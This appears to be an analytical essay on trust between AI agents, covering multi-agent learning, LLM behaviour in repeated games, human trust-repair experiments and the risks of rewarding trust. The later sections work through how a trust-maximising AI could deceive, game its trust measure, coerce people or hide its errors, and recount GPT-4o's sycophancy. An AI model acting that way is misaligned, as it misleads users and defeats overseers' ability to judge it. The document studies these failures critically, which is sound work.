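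These agents learned to extort naive learners. When two extorters then trained against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more. But agents that trained only with other learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because they had no chance to learn how their conduct changed what a partner learned. Training in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents avoided both extortion and mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues think LOLA works for the same reason, because it models its partner as a naive learner that starts from another LOLA agent's strategy. When they made LOLA look many steps ahead, the modelled partner became too much like a naive learner, and the LOLA agents tried to extort each other and got low rewards.

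In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate without separating them into naive and learning-aware ones. They trained small sequence models, networks that choose each move from the whole history of the current game. Each model played half its games against another learning model and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. The model's input didn't identify which it was facing, so it had to infer its partner's strategy during the game and adapt.

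This adaptation makes a model open to extortion, as a naive learner is, although the model adapts within a game. The models learned to exploit this weakness in each other and then moved from extortion to cooperation. Two changes to the training led to mutual defection instead. In one, the models trained only against other learners. In the other, they were told from the start which fixed strategy they were facing, or that their partner was a learner, so they had no need to adapt during the game. Giving an agent more information about its partner during training can therefore stop it from developing the habits that support cooperation. This doesn't show that a trained agent should ignore its partner's identity.

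Piche and colleagues adapted a different method, Advantage Alignment, to language models with 7 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, an act's "advantage" is how much better it turns out than the agent's average. Ordinary training reinforces an act in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment adds a term, so that the weight becomes

A₁ + βγ × A₂ × (discounted sum of the agent's earlier advantages)

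Here A₂ is the partner's advantage at the same moment of play, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the term. If an act has an advantage of 3 for the partner and the agent's earlier advantages add up to 2, the term raises the act's weight by 6βγ. If they add up to −2, it lowers the weight by the same amount. The agent thus learns to help its partner when the game has been going well for the agent, and to withhold help when it hasn't.

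In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with the full method averaged 2.96 a round, whereas those trained without the added term averaged 1.0. Piche and colleagues also built a game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players receive private rock, paper or scissors hands, and whoever has the winning hand values each coin ten times as much as the other. They exchange messages, which may be lies, and then say how many coins they want. The best joint policy is to be honest and give all the coins to the player who values them more. The average rewards per round were:

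| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two agents trained to maximise their joint reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Joint-reward agent and greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and joint-reward agent | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The reciprocating agents gave up some of the possible joint reward in return for protection against greedy partners. They also took advantage of partners that cooperated unconditionally. The method is not yet reliable because two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train a model from another family, Olmo 3, failed.

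### Unfamiliar partners and known endings

An agent may learn to reciprocate with the partners it trained with and still fail with others. Piche and colleagues paired agents from the same training run, so the 41.6 shows that an Advantage Alignment agent cooperates with its own copy. Agents from separate runs may have learned different signals or ideas of a fair split, and the result doesn't show whether they would cooperate when they first met. In a more encouraging test, new agents trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent to maximize only their own reward, and they learned to cooperate with it. Similar agents that trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from 2025 running with little reasoning, learned to exploit it, sometimes by telling it that scissors beat rock.

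A known last round can undermine cooperation even between familiar partners. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100 of a 100-round game, so a selfish player should defect in it. Round 99 then can't affect what happens in round 100, so the player should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Weis and colleagues always used 100 rounds to approximate an endless game, reasoning that their networks were too small for the difference to matter. An agent that could count rounds might have learned to defect near the end, and then progressively earlier.

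Language models differ in how they behave as a repeated game nears its end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89–95% through round 15 when models knew the current round number but not which round would be the last. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played ten-round games. Some still cooperated most of the time in the final round, where human rates are usually 10–20%. Others built up cooperation and exploited it at the end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested local models of up to 32 billion parameters and found none that reasoned backwards from a stated last round.

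### Trust or deterrence

Two agents that have learned to reciprocate can depend on each other for thousands of rounds. On one view, trust between agents is nothing more than this stable reciprocity. Hardin's encapsulated-interest account supports this view. If A trusts B because B has an interest in keeping the relationship going, then the discount condition specifies when that interest is strong enough. The reciprocity is also relational, because each agent's next move depends on their shared history. A proponent can ask what else trust would contribute, since a feeling of trust would not change any move.

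The opposing view is that these agents merely deter each other. Axelrod's best-known example of reciprocity was the First World War, in which soldiers in opposing trenches often held their fire as long as the other side did. They could predict each other's restraint, but each side's restraint depended on the other's ability to shoot back. Extortion is harder still to describe as trust, although it too produces stable responses. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemini model chose not to defect in a game with a 25% chance of ending each round. Its stated reasoning was that the partner would probably retaliate and that "maintaining trust and cooperation is key to maximizing my score", which Williamson would have called calculation rather than trust.

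Perret and colleagues measure trust by reduced monitoring, which can be used to separate trust from reciprocity. Tit-for-tat reciprocates, but by this measure it doesn't trust at all, because it checks its partner's move every round. In an earlier model, from *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), strategies that check only occasionally do best in long relationships of intermediate importance.

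Less monitoring weakens deterrence but need not remove it. Suppose A checks each of B's moves with probability c and retaliates permanently if it finds a defection. Defecting still gains B 2 points, but B now suffers the future loss only with probability c. B does better to cooperate if δ is at least 1/(1 + c), which is 0.5 when A checks every move, 0.8 when it checks a quarter of them, and 0.96 when it checks 4%. In a long relationship, A can therefore leave almost all of B's moves unchecked. That is considerable trust by Perret and colleagues' measure, even though B cooperates only because it might get caught. The two views are partly compatible, because reduced monitoring describes the trustor's conduct and deterrence describes the trustee's motive.

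Steady cooperation doesn't reveal B's motive, since both views predict it. They differ on what B will do when A can't retaliate, either because it's the last round or because A will never discover what B did. Many receivers in the one-shot trust game returned money even though the sender couldn't retaliate, so deterrence doesn't explain all human reciprocity. The language models that cooperated in round ten seem to pass the same test, and some of their written reasoning mentioned fairness. But the study that reported this could not rule out that the models weren't inclined to reason backwards from the end.

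The difference matters most to A when deterrence is about to stop working. If A and B both know that their contract ends in December, and A has no other evidence about B's motives, B's careful work up to November is weak evidence that B will be careful with the final batch of invoices. A should probably recheck that batch.

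## Violation and repair

Retaliation can keep a partner honest, but it can also ruin a good relationship if the first defection was an accident. K, the translator that let a supplier see A's confidential prices, may have been careless, incompetent or dishonest. To decide whether K can have confidential work again, A has to take five steps, and each draws on different records:

1. Notice the breach. A has to know what K had undertaken to do and have some way of finding out whether K did it. If A's ledger contains no commitment to secrecy, the supplier's knowledge of the prices is only an odd fact.
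2. Attribute it. K may have sent the prices by accident, failed to protect its mailbox, or sold them. A needs a record of the circumstances, including its own conduct, since A may have forgotten to mark the prices confidential.
3. Respond. A can excuse K, retaliate, ask for an explanation or demand amends. It has to store what it did and what K said, or it can't interpret K's next move as a reply.
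4. Test. A gives K work that would show whether the cause of the leak is gone. It should record which cause it was testing for and whether K knew about the test.
5. Restore. A lifts the restrictions it imposed on K. Unless it has stored what they were and what result would end them, they may outlast the reason for them.

An ordinary trust score skips every step between the first and the last. It falls after the leak and rises after each later success, regardless of what caused the leak or what K has done about it.

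### Accidents between retaliators

Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, also responds to a defection without attributing it to a cause. Suppose A and B both play it in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and A defects by accident. In the next round B retaliates, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. Their roles then reverse every round, so each alternates between 5 and 0, averaging 2.5.

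Only another accident can end this, and it is as likely to start mutual defection as mutual cooperation. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds cooperating, a quarter defecting, and half exploiting each other in turn. Each player therefore averages

(3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25

compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Making accidents rarer only delays the decline. If each player's moves go wrong 1% of the time, the expected payoff is down to about 2.6 by round 50. People have a similar problem. According to *(Re)building Cooperation*, a single failure to reciprocate in a repeated trust game can start a breakdown that is hard to repair even when both players would gain from repairing it.

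Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability q. It can't be too generous, or its partner will take advantage. A partner that defects once and then cooperates earns 5 in the first round and an average of 3q in the second, while steady cooperation earns 6. Defecting therefore doesn't pay as long as q is at most 1/3. A partner that always defects earns 5q + (1 − q) a round, which is no more than 3 as long as q is at most 1/2. If T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector, the most a player can safely forgive is

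q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3

This assumes that future points count as much as present ones. With a discount factor δ, the limit at these payoffs is 1 − 2/(3δ), which is 0.26 when δ is 0.9. The limit falls to zero when δ is 2/3, where even plain tit-for-tat barely deters defection.

When both players forgive with probability 1/3, an accident leads to two retaliations on average. With errors in 1% of moves, each player averages 2.97. Generous tit-for-tat achieves this with no more memory than plain tit-for-tat, but it forgives deliberate defections as often as accidents.

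Contrite tit-for-tat records who is at fault by giving each player good or bad standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating. Defection is justified only if the player has good standing and the partner doesn't. After A defects by accident, it has bad standing, so it cooperates in the next round and accepts B's retaliation. Both then cooperate again. The pair loses 2 points in total from the accident, compared with an average of 3 under generous tit-for-tat.

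To follow this strategy, A has to remember its own fault as well as B's, and the two standings form a very small relational state. If A kept only a score for B's conduct, the score would fall when B retaliated, and A would punish B for responding to A's own mistake.

The record helps only if both players agree on it. If B's record wrongly shows a defection by A, B's retaliation looks unprovoked to A, and they start alternating defections just as two plain tit-for-tat players would. Generous tit-for-tat would still recover, because it forgives at random, regardless of who defected first.

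### Apologies, denials and promises

Players in these games communicate only through their moves, whereas K can explain itself. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, studied whether it is better to apologise for a violation or deny it. They asked 200 business students to act as managers hiring a tax accountant and showed them a videotaped interview in which a recruiter raised an unproven report that the applicant had understated a client's income on a tax return. In one version the applicant had allegedly not known the tax rules, and in the other she had allegedly done it on purpose. She then either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

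The students rated her from 1 to 7. A separate group of 71 students had rated her just before and just after the accusation, without hearing her reply:

| Accusation and rating | Before | After the accusation | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules: integrity | 5.32 | 3.51 | 5.32 | 4.27 |
| Didn't know the rules: would hire | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
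| Did it on purpose: integrity | 5.11 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Did it on purpose: would hire | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

An apology worked better than a denial for a lack of knowledge, and a denial worked better for dishonesty. The responsibilities that students would give her followed the same pattern, but their ratings of her competence and their general willingness to take a risk on her did not.

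Kim and colleagues explain the difference by how people interpret single acts. An unskilled person can't produce a skilled performance, so one success is good evidence of ability, and one failure is only weak evidence against it because anyone can have a bad day. Dishonest people often behave honestly, especially when someone is watching, so an honest act is weak evidence of integrity, while a dishonest act is strong evidence against it. Apologizing means admitting the act in both cases, but the admission does much more damage when the act was dishonest.

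This could be sound reasoning rather than prejudice. Suppose dishonest checkers commit fraud on 5% of invoices, and honest ones appear to commit it on 0.1% because A occasionally mistakes an error for fraud. One apparent fraud multiplies the odds that a checker is dishonest by 50, and each clean invoice divides them by 1.05, so A needs 78 clean invoices to cancel one apparent fraud. Now suppose skilled checkers catch 60% of expert forgeries and unskilled ones catch 5%. One catch multiplies the odds that a checker is skilled by 12, and one miss divides them by 2.4, so a catch outweighs two misses. An agent that updates one score by the same rule after every kind of failure can't handle both cases correctly.

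In a second experiment, 444 students saw the same interviews and then an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. If she was ruled guilty of deliberate fraud, her integrity rating was about the same whether she had denied it (2.72) or apologised (2.63), but students were less willing to hire her after the false denial (2.82) than after the apology (4.07). If she was ruled innocent, her integrity rating was lower when she had apologised for fraud (3.39) than when she had denied it (5.30).

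Kim and colleagues warn that such reactions can reward guilty people for lying. If A reacted like these students and K had sold the prices, K would do best to deny it whenever proof was unlikely to emerge. A could reduce that incentive by recording what K said as well as what it did, and penalising a denial heavily if proof emerged. The students were also judging a stranger who hadn't harmed them. Kim and colleagues cite another experiment in which admitting the act restored cooperation better after short interactions, while denying it worked better after longer ones.

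Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, studied people who had been let down. Their 262 participants played seven rounds of a trust game. In each round they could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, who would receive $18 and decide how much to return. The partner in fact followed a script that returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Before the first two rounds, half of the participants received messages falsely promising a return of $12. Participants learned the partner's choice even when they had kept their money. Before round three, the partner sent a promise to return $9 every time, an apology, both, or neither.

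The promise raised the rate of passing money in round three by 58 percentage points among participants who had received no false messages, but by only about 7 points among those who had. By round six, good conduct without any message was nearly as effective as good conduct with a promise. The apology had no significant effect on recovery, perhaps because it contained no explanation, compensation or promise. The apology in Kim and colleagues' study had included an assurance about the future.

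In round six, participants who had received the false messages and no later message were still 36 points less likely to pass money. Schweitzer and colleagues estimate a permanent loss of 37 points and claim that trust never fully recovers after deception. That claim is stronger than the evidence, because they extrapolate from only four rounds of good conduct before the final one. The lies also persuaded more participants to pass money in round two, so more of them lost it.

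A partner who lied would have earned less over the six rounds than one who stayed silent. On average across the different later messages, the liar would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for the silent partner. In the next four rounds, the liar would have earned $3.95 a round, compared with $6.48.

Both groups had seen the partner return the same sums, so a score based only on those sums would not differ between them. A reductionist could count each false message as a broken promise and lower the score further. But the score would then have to distinguish what the partner did from what it said, because the lies weakened the later promise much more than stinginess alone did.

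Promises and apologies may also lose their effect when failures continue. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) studied a robot co-worker that made repeated mistakes. According to Safety+Health's *‘Three strikes’*, the robot tried explanations, apologies, denials and promises to do better, but after three mistakes none of them won back people's trust. The University of Michigan School of Information reports Esterwood's advice that a robot should be sure it has mastered a new task before it tries to repair trust. This makes sense because a robot that promises to do better and then fails again violates trust a second time.

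### Why amends should cost something

If an apology requires no sacrifice and A accepts it, partners that leak will learn to apologise as often as discreet ones, and A will learn nothing from K's apology. Amends that require a sacrifice can be more informative, because a partner that expects to fail again has less to gain from making them.

Suppose A gives K confidential contracts until one leaks, and K earns $50 on each. A discreet partner, which leaks 5% of the time, can expect 20 contracts worth $1,000 in total, while a leaky one, which leaks half the time, can expect two worth $100. If K has to pay A $300 in compensation before getting more work, only a discreet partner would gain by paying. A can therefore infer from the payment that K is discreet, and its estimate of the chance that K keeps the next secret rises from 0.68, based on K's record alone, to 0.95.

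This works only if K knows its own type and can't profit from a leak. A leaky partner that could sell the prices for $400 would expect to make $500 in total, so it would pay the $300 too. A discreet partner might also be unable to afford the payment. Even then, compensation helps A in a way that words don't, because it covers part of the loss.

People make costly amends in the trust game. King-Casas, Sharp and colleagues (2008), in *The Rupture and Repair of Cooperation in Borderline Personality Disorder*, recruited 55 people with the disorder, which often involves unstable relationships. In a related later study, the same two players repeat the game for ten rounds, and the investor gets $20 each round (see the figure *Classification of investors*).

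When an investor becomes wary and sends little, a trustee can respond by repaying a large share, a practice known as coaxing. For example, a trustee who receives $12 from a $4 investment could return $8 and keep $4. If this persuades the investor to send $12 in the next round, the two will have $36 to divide. *A Model of Trust Processes in Borderline Personality Disorder* reports that patients with the disorder coaxed less often than the comparison group. According to the British Psychological Society, the patients didn't try to restore the investor's trust, and cooperation collapsed.

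The patients may have failed to notice that anything was wrong. The US National Institute of Mental Health reports that in healthy participants, activity in the anterior insula, a brain area that responds to unfair treatment, was higher when offers were lower, but in the patients it didn't follow the size of the offer. If so, their repairs failed at the first step, before they could consider apology or amends. But this brain activity is only indirect evidence of what they noticed. *The paradoxical decline and growth of trust* also describes a later experiment that found no difference between patients and healthy people in how much they invested during a breach or the repair that followed. The patients were investors in that experiment, so it doesn't contradict the finding about coaxing, but it suggests that their difficulty may not extend to every part of repair.

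### Checking as the price of distrust

These experiments concern people's trust in other people or in robots. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen (2026) studied how language models form, lose and recover trust in one another. She measured trust by how much they paid to check a teammate's work.

Three copies of a model play a series of escape games with a scripted fourth teammate. They need a four-part password, and each player can solve the puzzle for one part. For the other parts, a player sees only who has endorsed an answer. In each round, a player can pass, pay a coin to check one of the other puzzles, or volunteer a password. The right password frees every surviving player, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates a player at random. Each player starts with four coins and, if it escapes, scores the number it has left. Trusting the teammate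 instead of checking its puzzle therefore saves a coin, but if its answer is wrong, a player that volunteers the password dies.

Models differ greatly in how cautious they are to begin with, so Chen compared each model with a memoryless version of itself. This version reasons normally within a game but remembers nothing from earlier games. If a model with memory checks less than its memoryless version, Chen counts the difference as trust. The table shows checks per game for the memoryless version, with a teammate who was always right, and with one who was wrong only in the first game. The last two columns show the share of checks aimed at that teammate:

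| Model | No memory | Always right | Wrong once | Share, no memory | Share, wrong once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

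The first four models checked 58% to 85% less when the teammate was always right. An early failure cancelled the whole reduction for Gemini Pro and part of it for Opus and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro aimed many more of their checks at the teammate that had failed, while Opus and Sonnet spread theirs over the whole team, including players that had made no mistakes.

Chen argues that the models weren't simply learning to save coins, because their checking depended on the teammate's record. This evidence is weaker for Sonnet, which made as many checks after one early failure as with a perfect teammate. But when the teammate was right for three games and then wrong for two, Sonnet's checks rose to 2.9 a game and Opus's to 2.5.

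The models also responded to the spacing of failures. In series of 11 games, the teammate failed either in games 1 and 2 or in games 1 and 5. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate after the adjacent failures and 24% after the separated ones. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. The spacing affected whom the models checked but hardly changed the total number of checks.

These averages leave out the games in which the teammate failed. For the separated failures, three of the remaining nine games came before the second failure, which makes the comparison uneven. If Opus made the same number of checks in every game and aimed a quarter of them at the teammate in those three, as it did after a single early failure, its share in the other six was about 0.43. That closes some of the gap with 0.53. The same correction hardly changes Sonnet's result. But under a third schedule, with adjacent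 failures in games 4 and 5, Opus's share was only 0.27, lower than after the separated failures, perhaps because the teammate had started well.

If the larger effect is real, it is evidence against simple counting, because two failures in 11 games give the same count however they are arranged. A forgetting factor, which gives recent events more weight, predicts more suspicion after the separated failures, because one of them is more recent. Chen suggests that the models carry a compressed story from game to game, in which two failures in a row by the teammate, D, become "D is unreliable".

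But a single number could produce the same pattern. Suppose a suspicion score starts at 0 and rises by 1 after each failure. After each success it halves, or falls by only 2% if it is above 1.5. Failures in games 1 and 2 take the score to 2, and it is still 1.67 after game 11. With failures in games 1 and 5, the score never goes above 1.13 and ends at 0.02. The experiment can therefore rule out some ways of updating a score, but it doesn't show that the models needed a fuller record.

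Too much suspicion lowered scores in this game. Gemini Flash, which never reduced its checking by much, scored worst on every schedule, and 99% of its deaths in the series with failures happened because nobody volunteered. GPT-5.1 scored best throughout. Gemini Pro scored 3.79 coins a game with a perfect teammate but only 1.92 after two early failures, whereas Sonnet fell only from 3.08 to 2.71. These rankings depend on the game's penalty for delay, and another game might have a heavier penalty for careless trust. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, and Chen ran each failure schedule only ten times per model and the reliable teammate only five times. She treats differences between models as descriptive.

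### Testing a partner and restoring trust

Chen's models and Schweitzer and colleagues' participants kept getting evidence about a partner they distrusted, but A no longer does because it has stopped giving K confidential work. A could start again with contracts whose prices will soon be public anyway, so that a leak would do little harm. On A's earlier figures, seven such contracts without a leak would be enough. K shouldn't know which contracts these are, or it could behave well only on them. The contracts also have to test whatever caused the original leak. If K gave up the prices because a supplier pressed it, seven contracts that no supplier asks about would show very little.

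Simulated agents can return to a partner after a betrayal without an elaborate state. *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026) simulated a partner over 80 baseline rounds, 40 of betrayal and 80 of repair. Most of the agents stored a number for each partner that affected how decisively they acted on their plans. After the repair began, the default agent chose the partner 58.4% of the time, and a version without this number 58.6%. Their payoffs recovered to 102% and 104% of the level before the betrayal, respectively. The default agent came back slightly sooner, after an average of 10.3 rounds instead of 12.4, but these averages leave out runs in which an agent never came back. The number made no clear difference to repair, though each version had only 20 runs.

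A harder problem is whether A should treat restored trust like trust that was never broken. Suppose K's leak came from an unprotected mailbox, K says it has secured the mailbox, and after some successful tests A puts the probability that K is discreet at 0.9. A assigns the same probability to L, another translator, who has never leaked anything. If every partner is either discreet or leaky and never changes, A can treat K and L alike, because the probability includes everything A can learn from their pasts about the next contract. A leak would then lower both estimates equally.

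That stops being true once K has given an explanation. If prices leak from L's mailbox, L may just need to secure it. If they leak from K's mailbox again, K either failed to secure it or lied about having done so, and A has reason to doubt K's other statements. A should therefore update differently on the same event, although both scores were 0.9. To do this, A has to remember what K said it had fixed.

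## Whether trust can be an objective to maximise

K has a reason to regain A's trust, because that trust brings it work. Suppose K's designer also rewards K directly whenever A's estimate of K rises. That estimate, say 0.9, is part of A's state, because A learned it and uses it to decide which contracts to give K. It now also determines K's reward, so K learns to raise it.

This matters most when A's level of trust is wrong. If K deserves only 0.7, A loses money by acting on 0.9 and has a reason to correct it, while K has a reason to keep A from finding out. Rewarding A for trusting K would not help, because A could earn the reward by never checking K's work. On Hieronymi's account, such a reward is also the kind of reason that cannot support a belief that K will keep a secret.

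### A system that maximises trust

A 2022 proposal would give an advanced AI system the goal of maximising the total trust that human adults can be expected to place in it over time. Its two proposers called such a system a trust-maximiser and argued that this goal might make honesty the best strategy. Most deceivers need trust only briefly. A scammer needs it until the money arrives, and a politician may need it only until the election. A trust-maximiser would need trust indefinitely, and lies get harder to maintain over time. One discovered lie could also quickly destroy trust that took years to build.

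A small calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose people give an honest system a trust score of 0.6 in every period. They give a deceptive one 0.9 until they catch it lying, and nothing afterwards. If γ is the discount factor and q is the chance of exposure in each period, the expected totals are

- Honest: 0.6/(1 − γ)
- Deceptive: 0.9/(1 − γ(1 − q))

Honesty earns more if q is above about 5.6% when γ is 0.9, or above about 0.5% when γ is 0.99. Giving more weight to the future therefore favours honesty, but a sufficiently skilled liar still does better by lying. The proposers acknowledged that a very powerful system might deceive people so well that they could never find out.

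They also saw a danger in giving the future too much weight. A system might imprison everyone alive to prevent a war, expecting many later generations to be grateful. They therefore suggested discounting future trust, but discounting also makes deception more attractive.

One of several objections in the discussion that followed was that a system would game any measure of trust as soon as it could do so safely. The proposers had already noted that it might bribe or threaten people into giving favourable survey answers, and had suggested also measuring whether people used the system and followed its advice. They replied that gaming the measure would undermine justified trust, meaning trust in a system that deserves it, so an honest strategy rules it out. But this assumes that the reward measures justified trust. To measure that, someone would have to find out whether the system was trustworthy,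 and could then reward trustworthiness directly.

Another critic imagined a system that quickly built up trust by any available means, then killed everyone before they could lower their ratings, freezing the score. The proposers answered that the goal was the sum of trust over time and that dead people trust nobody, so the system would gain by keeping people alive. This removes the reason for killing everyone, if the programmers implement the definition correctly. If they instead measured the share of people who follow the system's advice, killing everyone would make that share 0/0, and the score would depend on how the program handled division by zero. A system could also freeze its score without killing anyone, by preventing people from learning anything new about it.

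A system that maximises the sum of trust across people might do better by increasing the population than by deserving more trust. Ten billion people with an average trust of 0.5 give a higher total than five billion with an average of 0.9.

The critic added that a system that learns imperfectly might settle on a bad plan even if honesty would do better in the end. The proposers agreed and said their idea was far from a workable solution to the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

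Another objection was that people often keep trusting leaders they know to be liars. The proposers answered that such followers trust the leader to be on their side without believing everything he says. This is plausible, but the designer then has to decide which kind of trust to maximise. A similar problem arose with Buyl and colleagues' language models, where methods that raised one measure of trust often failed to raise another.

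The proposers also considered adding a rule that the system must always be honest. If the designer could define and enforce such a rule, most of the system's safety would come from it. The trust goal would still reward the system for finding statements that are technically honest but misleading.

### When faking scores higher

K's case shows how a reward for being trusted can favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose K's translations contain an error in 20% of contracts, or 10% if K takes extra care. K can report its errors or hide them, and A discovers a quarter of the hidden ones. Each error that A discovers costs it $50 to fix, while each undiscovered error costs it $500. In the long run, A's score for K is the share of contracts in which A knows of no error.

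| K's behaviour | Errors | Errors A knows about | A's score for K | Average cost to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, reports errors | 10% | 10% | 0.90 | $5.00 |
| Careless, reports errors | 20% | 20% | 0.80 | $10.00 |
| Careful, hides errors | 10% | 2.5% | 0.975 | $38.75 |
| Careless, hides errors | 20% | 5% | 0.95 | $77.50 |

If K's reward is the score A gives it, K should hide its errors whether or not it is careful. Once it hides them, extra care raises the score by only 0.025, so even a small penalty on K's time would make carelessness the better choice. A would then give its highest practical score to the partner that causes it the greatest loss.

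A could count each hidden error it finds as several ordinary ones. Since it finds a quarter of them, it would have to count each as more than four for a careful K to lose by hiding errors. If it found only 1%, it would have to count each as more than 100. A would also have to distinguish errors that K hid from errors that K had missed, or it would punish honest mistakes just as heavily.

### A model trained on users' approval

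In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models, because the update had made the model too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

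Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy at that stage and relied on the users' response. It completed the release on Friday, 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

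The OpenAI episode resembles K's case in that the people whose approval helped to train and test the model were also the people it misled, so their approval was poor evidence of whether anything was wrong. But a thumbs-up is not the same as trust, and OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the ratings did by themselves.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This is the trust-maximiser's argument again, with the same limit. Measuring satisfaction later helps only if users eventually find out that the advice was bad.

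*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about trust. It reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict of their own. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Rewarding a model for higher scores on these three measures would have trained it to be more sycophantic. However, the study measured trust after brief use, and people might trust the model less if its advice turned out badly.

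### Utility models that recommend betrayal

Leaving trust out of an agent's goals may be risky, as may rewarding the agent for being trusted. Kuipers (2022) argues in *Trust and Cooperation* that an agent maximising utility can choose to exploit its partner because its utility model omits trust. His example is the original prisoner's dilemma, in which two partners in crime are arrested. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other gets four years in prison. Both get one year if both stay silent, and three if both testify. Each gets a shorter sentence by testifying, whatever the other does.

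Kuipers changes the model by adding a point for staying silent and subtracting one for testifying, to reflect the trustworthiness a player has demonstrated. Counting each year in prison as −1, a player's points before and after the change are:

| | Partner stays silent | Partner testifies |
|---|---|---|
| You stay silent | −1 becomes 0 | −4 becomes −3 |
| You testify | 0 becomes −1 | −3 becomes −4 |

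Silence is now the better choice in both columns, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Kuipers replies to this objection that the change is deliberate, because a model whose recommendation leaves both players worse off was probably the wrong model.

His extra points depend on what the player does, not on what anyone believes about it, so K could not earn them by deceiving A unless it could also deceive whoever awards them. This makes them safer than a reward for being trusted. But they outweigh the temptation to testify only because testifying saves one year. If it saved three, the same points would not be enough, and the designer would have to decide how many more to add. The points also reward silence towards a partner who always testifies. Greedy partners exploited Piche and colleagues' joint-reward agents this way, and an extortionate partner could too. A bonus that depended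 on the partner's earlier conduct would avoid this, but the agent would have to remember that conduct.

Repeated play can make cooperation worthwhile for each player without any bonus. Kuipers considers this solution fragile because it gives different results for finite and endless games and usually requires the players to repeat the same game. He also points out that an analysis of repeated play between two partners can leave out harm to others. If one agent cheats a newcomer, the newcomer may become warier of everyone, and other agents lose opportunities to cooperate. Kuipers compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which people pursuing their own interests use up something they all depend on.

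However, a designer can include that loss in A's utility, so it isn't an argument against maximising utility. Kuipers calls game theory a powerful tool when the model is well formulated. He objects to utility measures that leave out something important, but this objection doesn't imply that any agent should maximise the trust others have in it.

### What a reward can express

Kuipers assumes that a designer can correct a utility measure by adding the missing part. For some goals, this is impossible if the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current situation and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who wants to give a learning agent a reward that makes it do a particular task. The designer can describe the task as a set of acceptable policies (rules for what to do in each situation), a ranking of policies,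 or a ranking of sequences of events. They prove that, for each kind of description, some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. One such task is to move around a grid always in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

A requirement to treat partners equally has the same structure. Suppose K may show A's delivery schedule to both of two suppliers or to neither, but not to only one. Let x be the reward K gains by showing it to the first supplier, and y the reward it gains by showing it to the second. The acceptable policies must earn more than the unacceptable ones, which leads to a contradiction:

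- Showing both must beat showing only the first, so x + y > x, and y must be positive.
- Showing neither must beat showing only the second, so 0 > y, and y must be negative.

No values of x and y work, because the reward for the second decision can't depend on the first. If K's state includes what it showed the first supplier, the designer can give K a point for treating the second supplier the same way.

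Abel and colleagues found such tasks even among randomly sampled sets of acceptable policies. In small environments, nearly every setting they tried included some sets that no reward could express. Tasks were harder to express when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The researchers also found efficient methods for checking whether a suitable reward exists and constructing it if it does.

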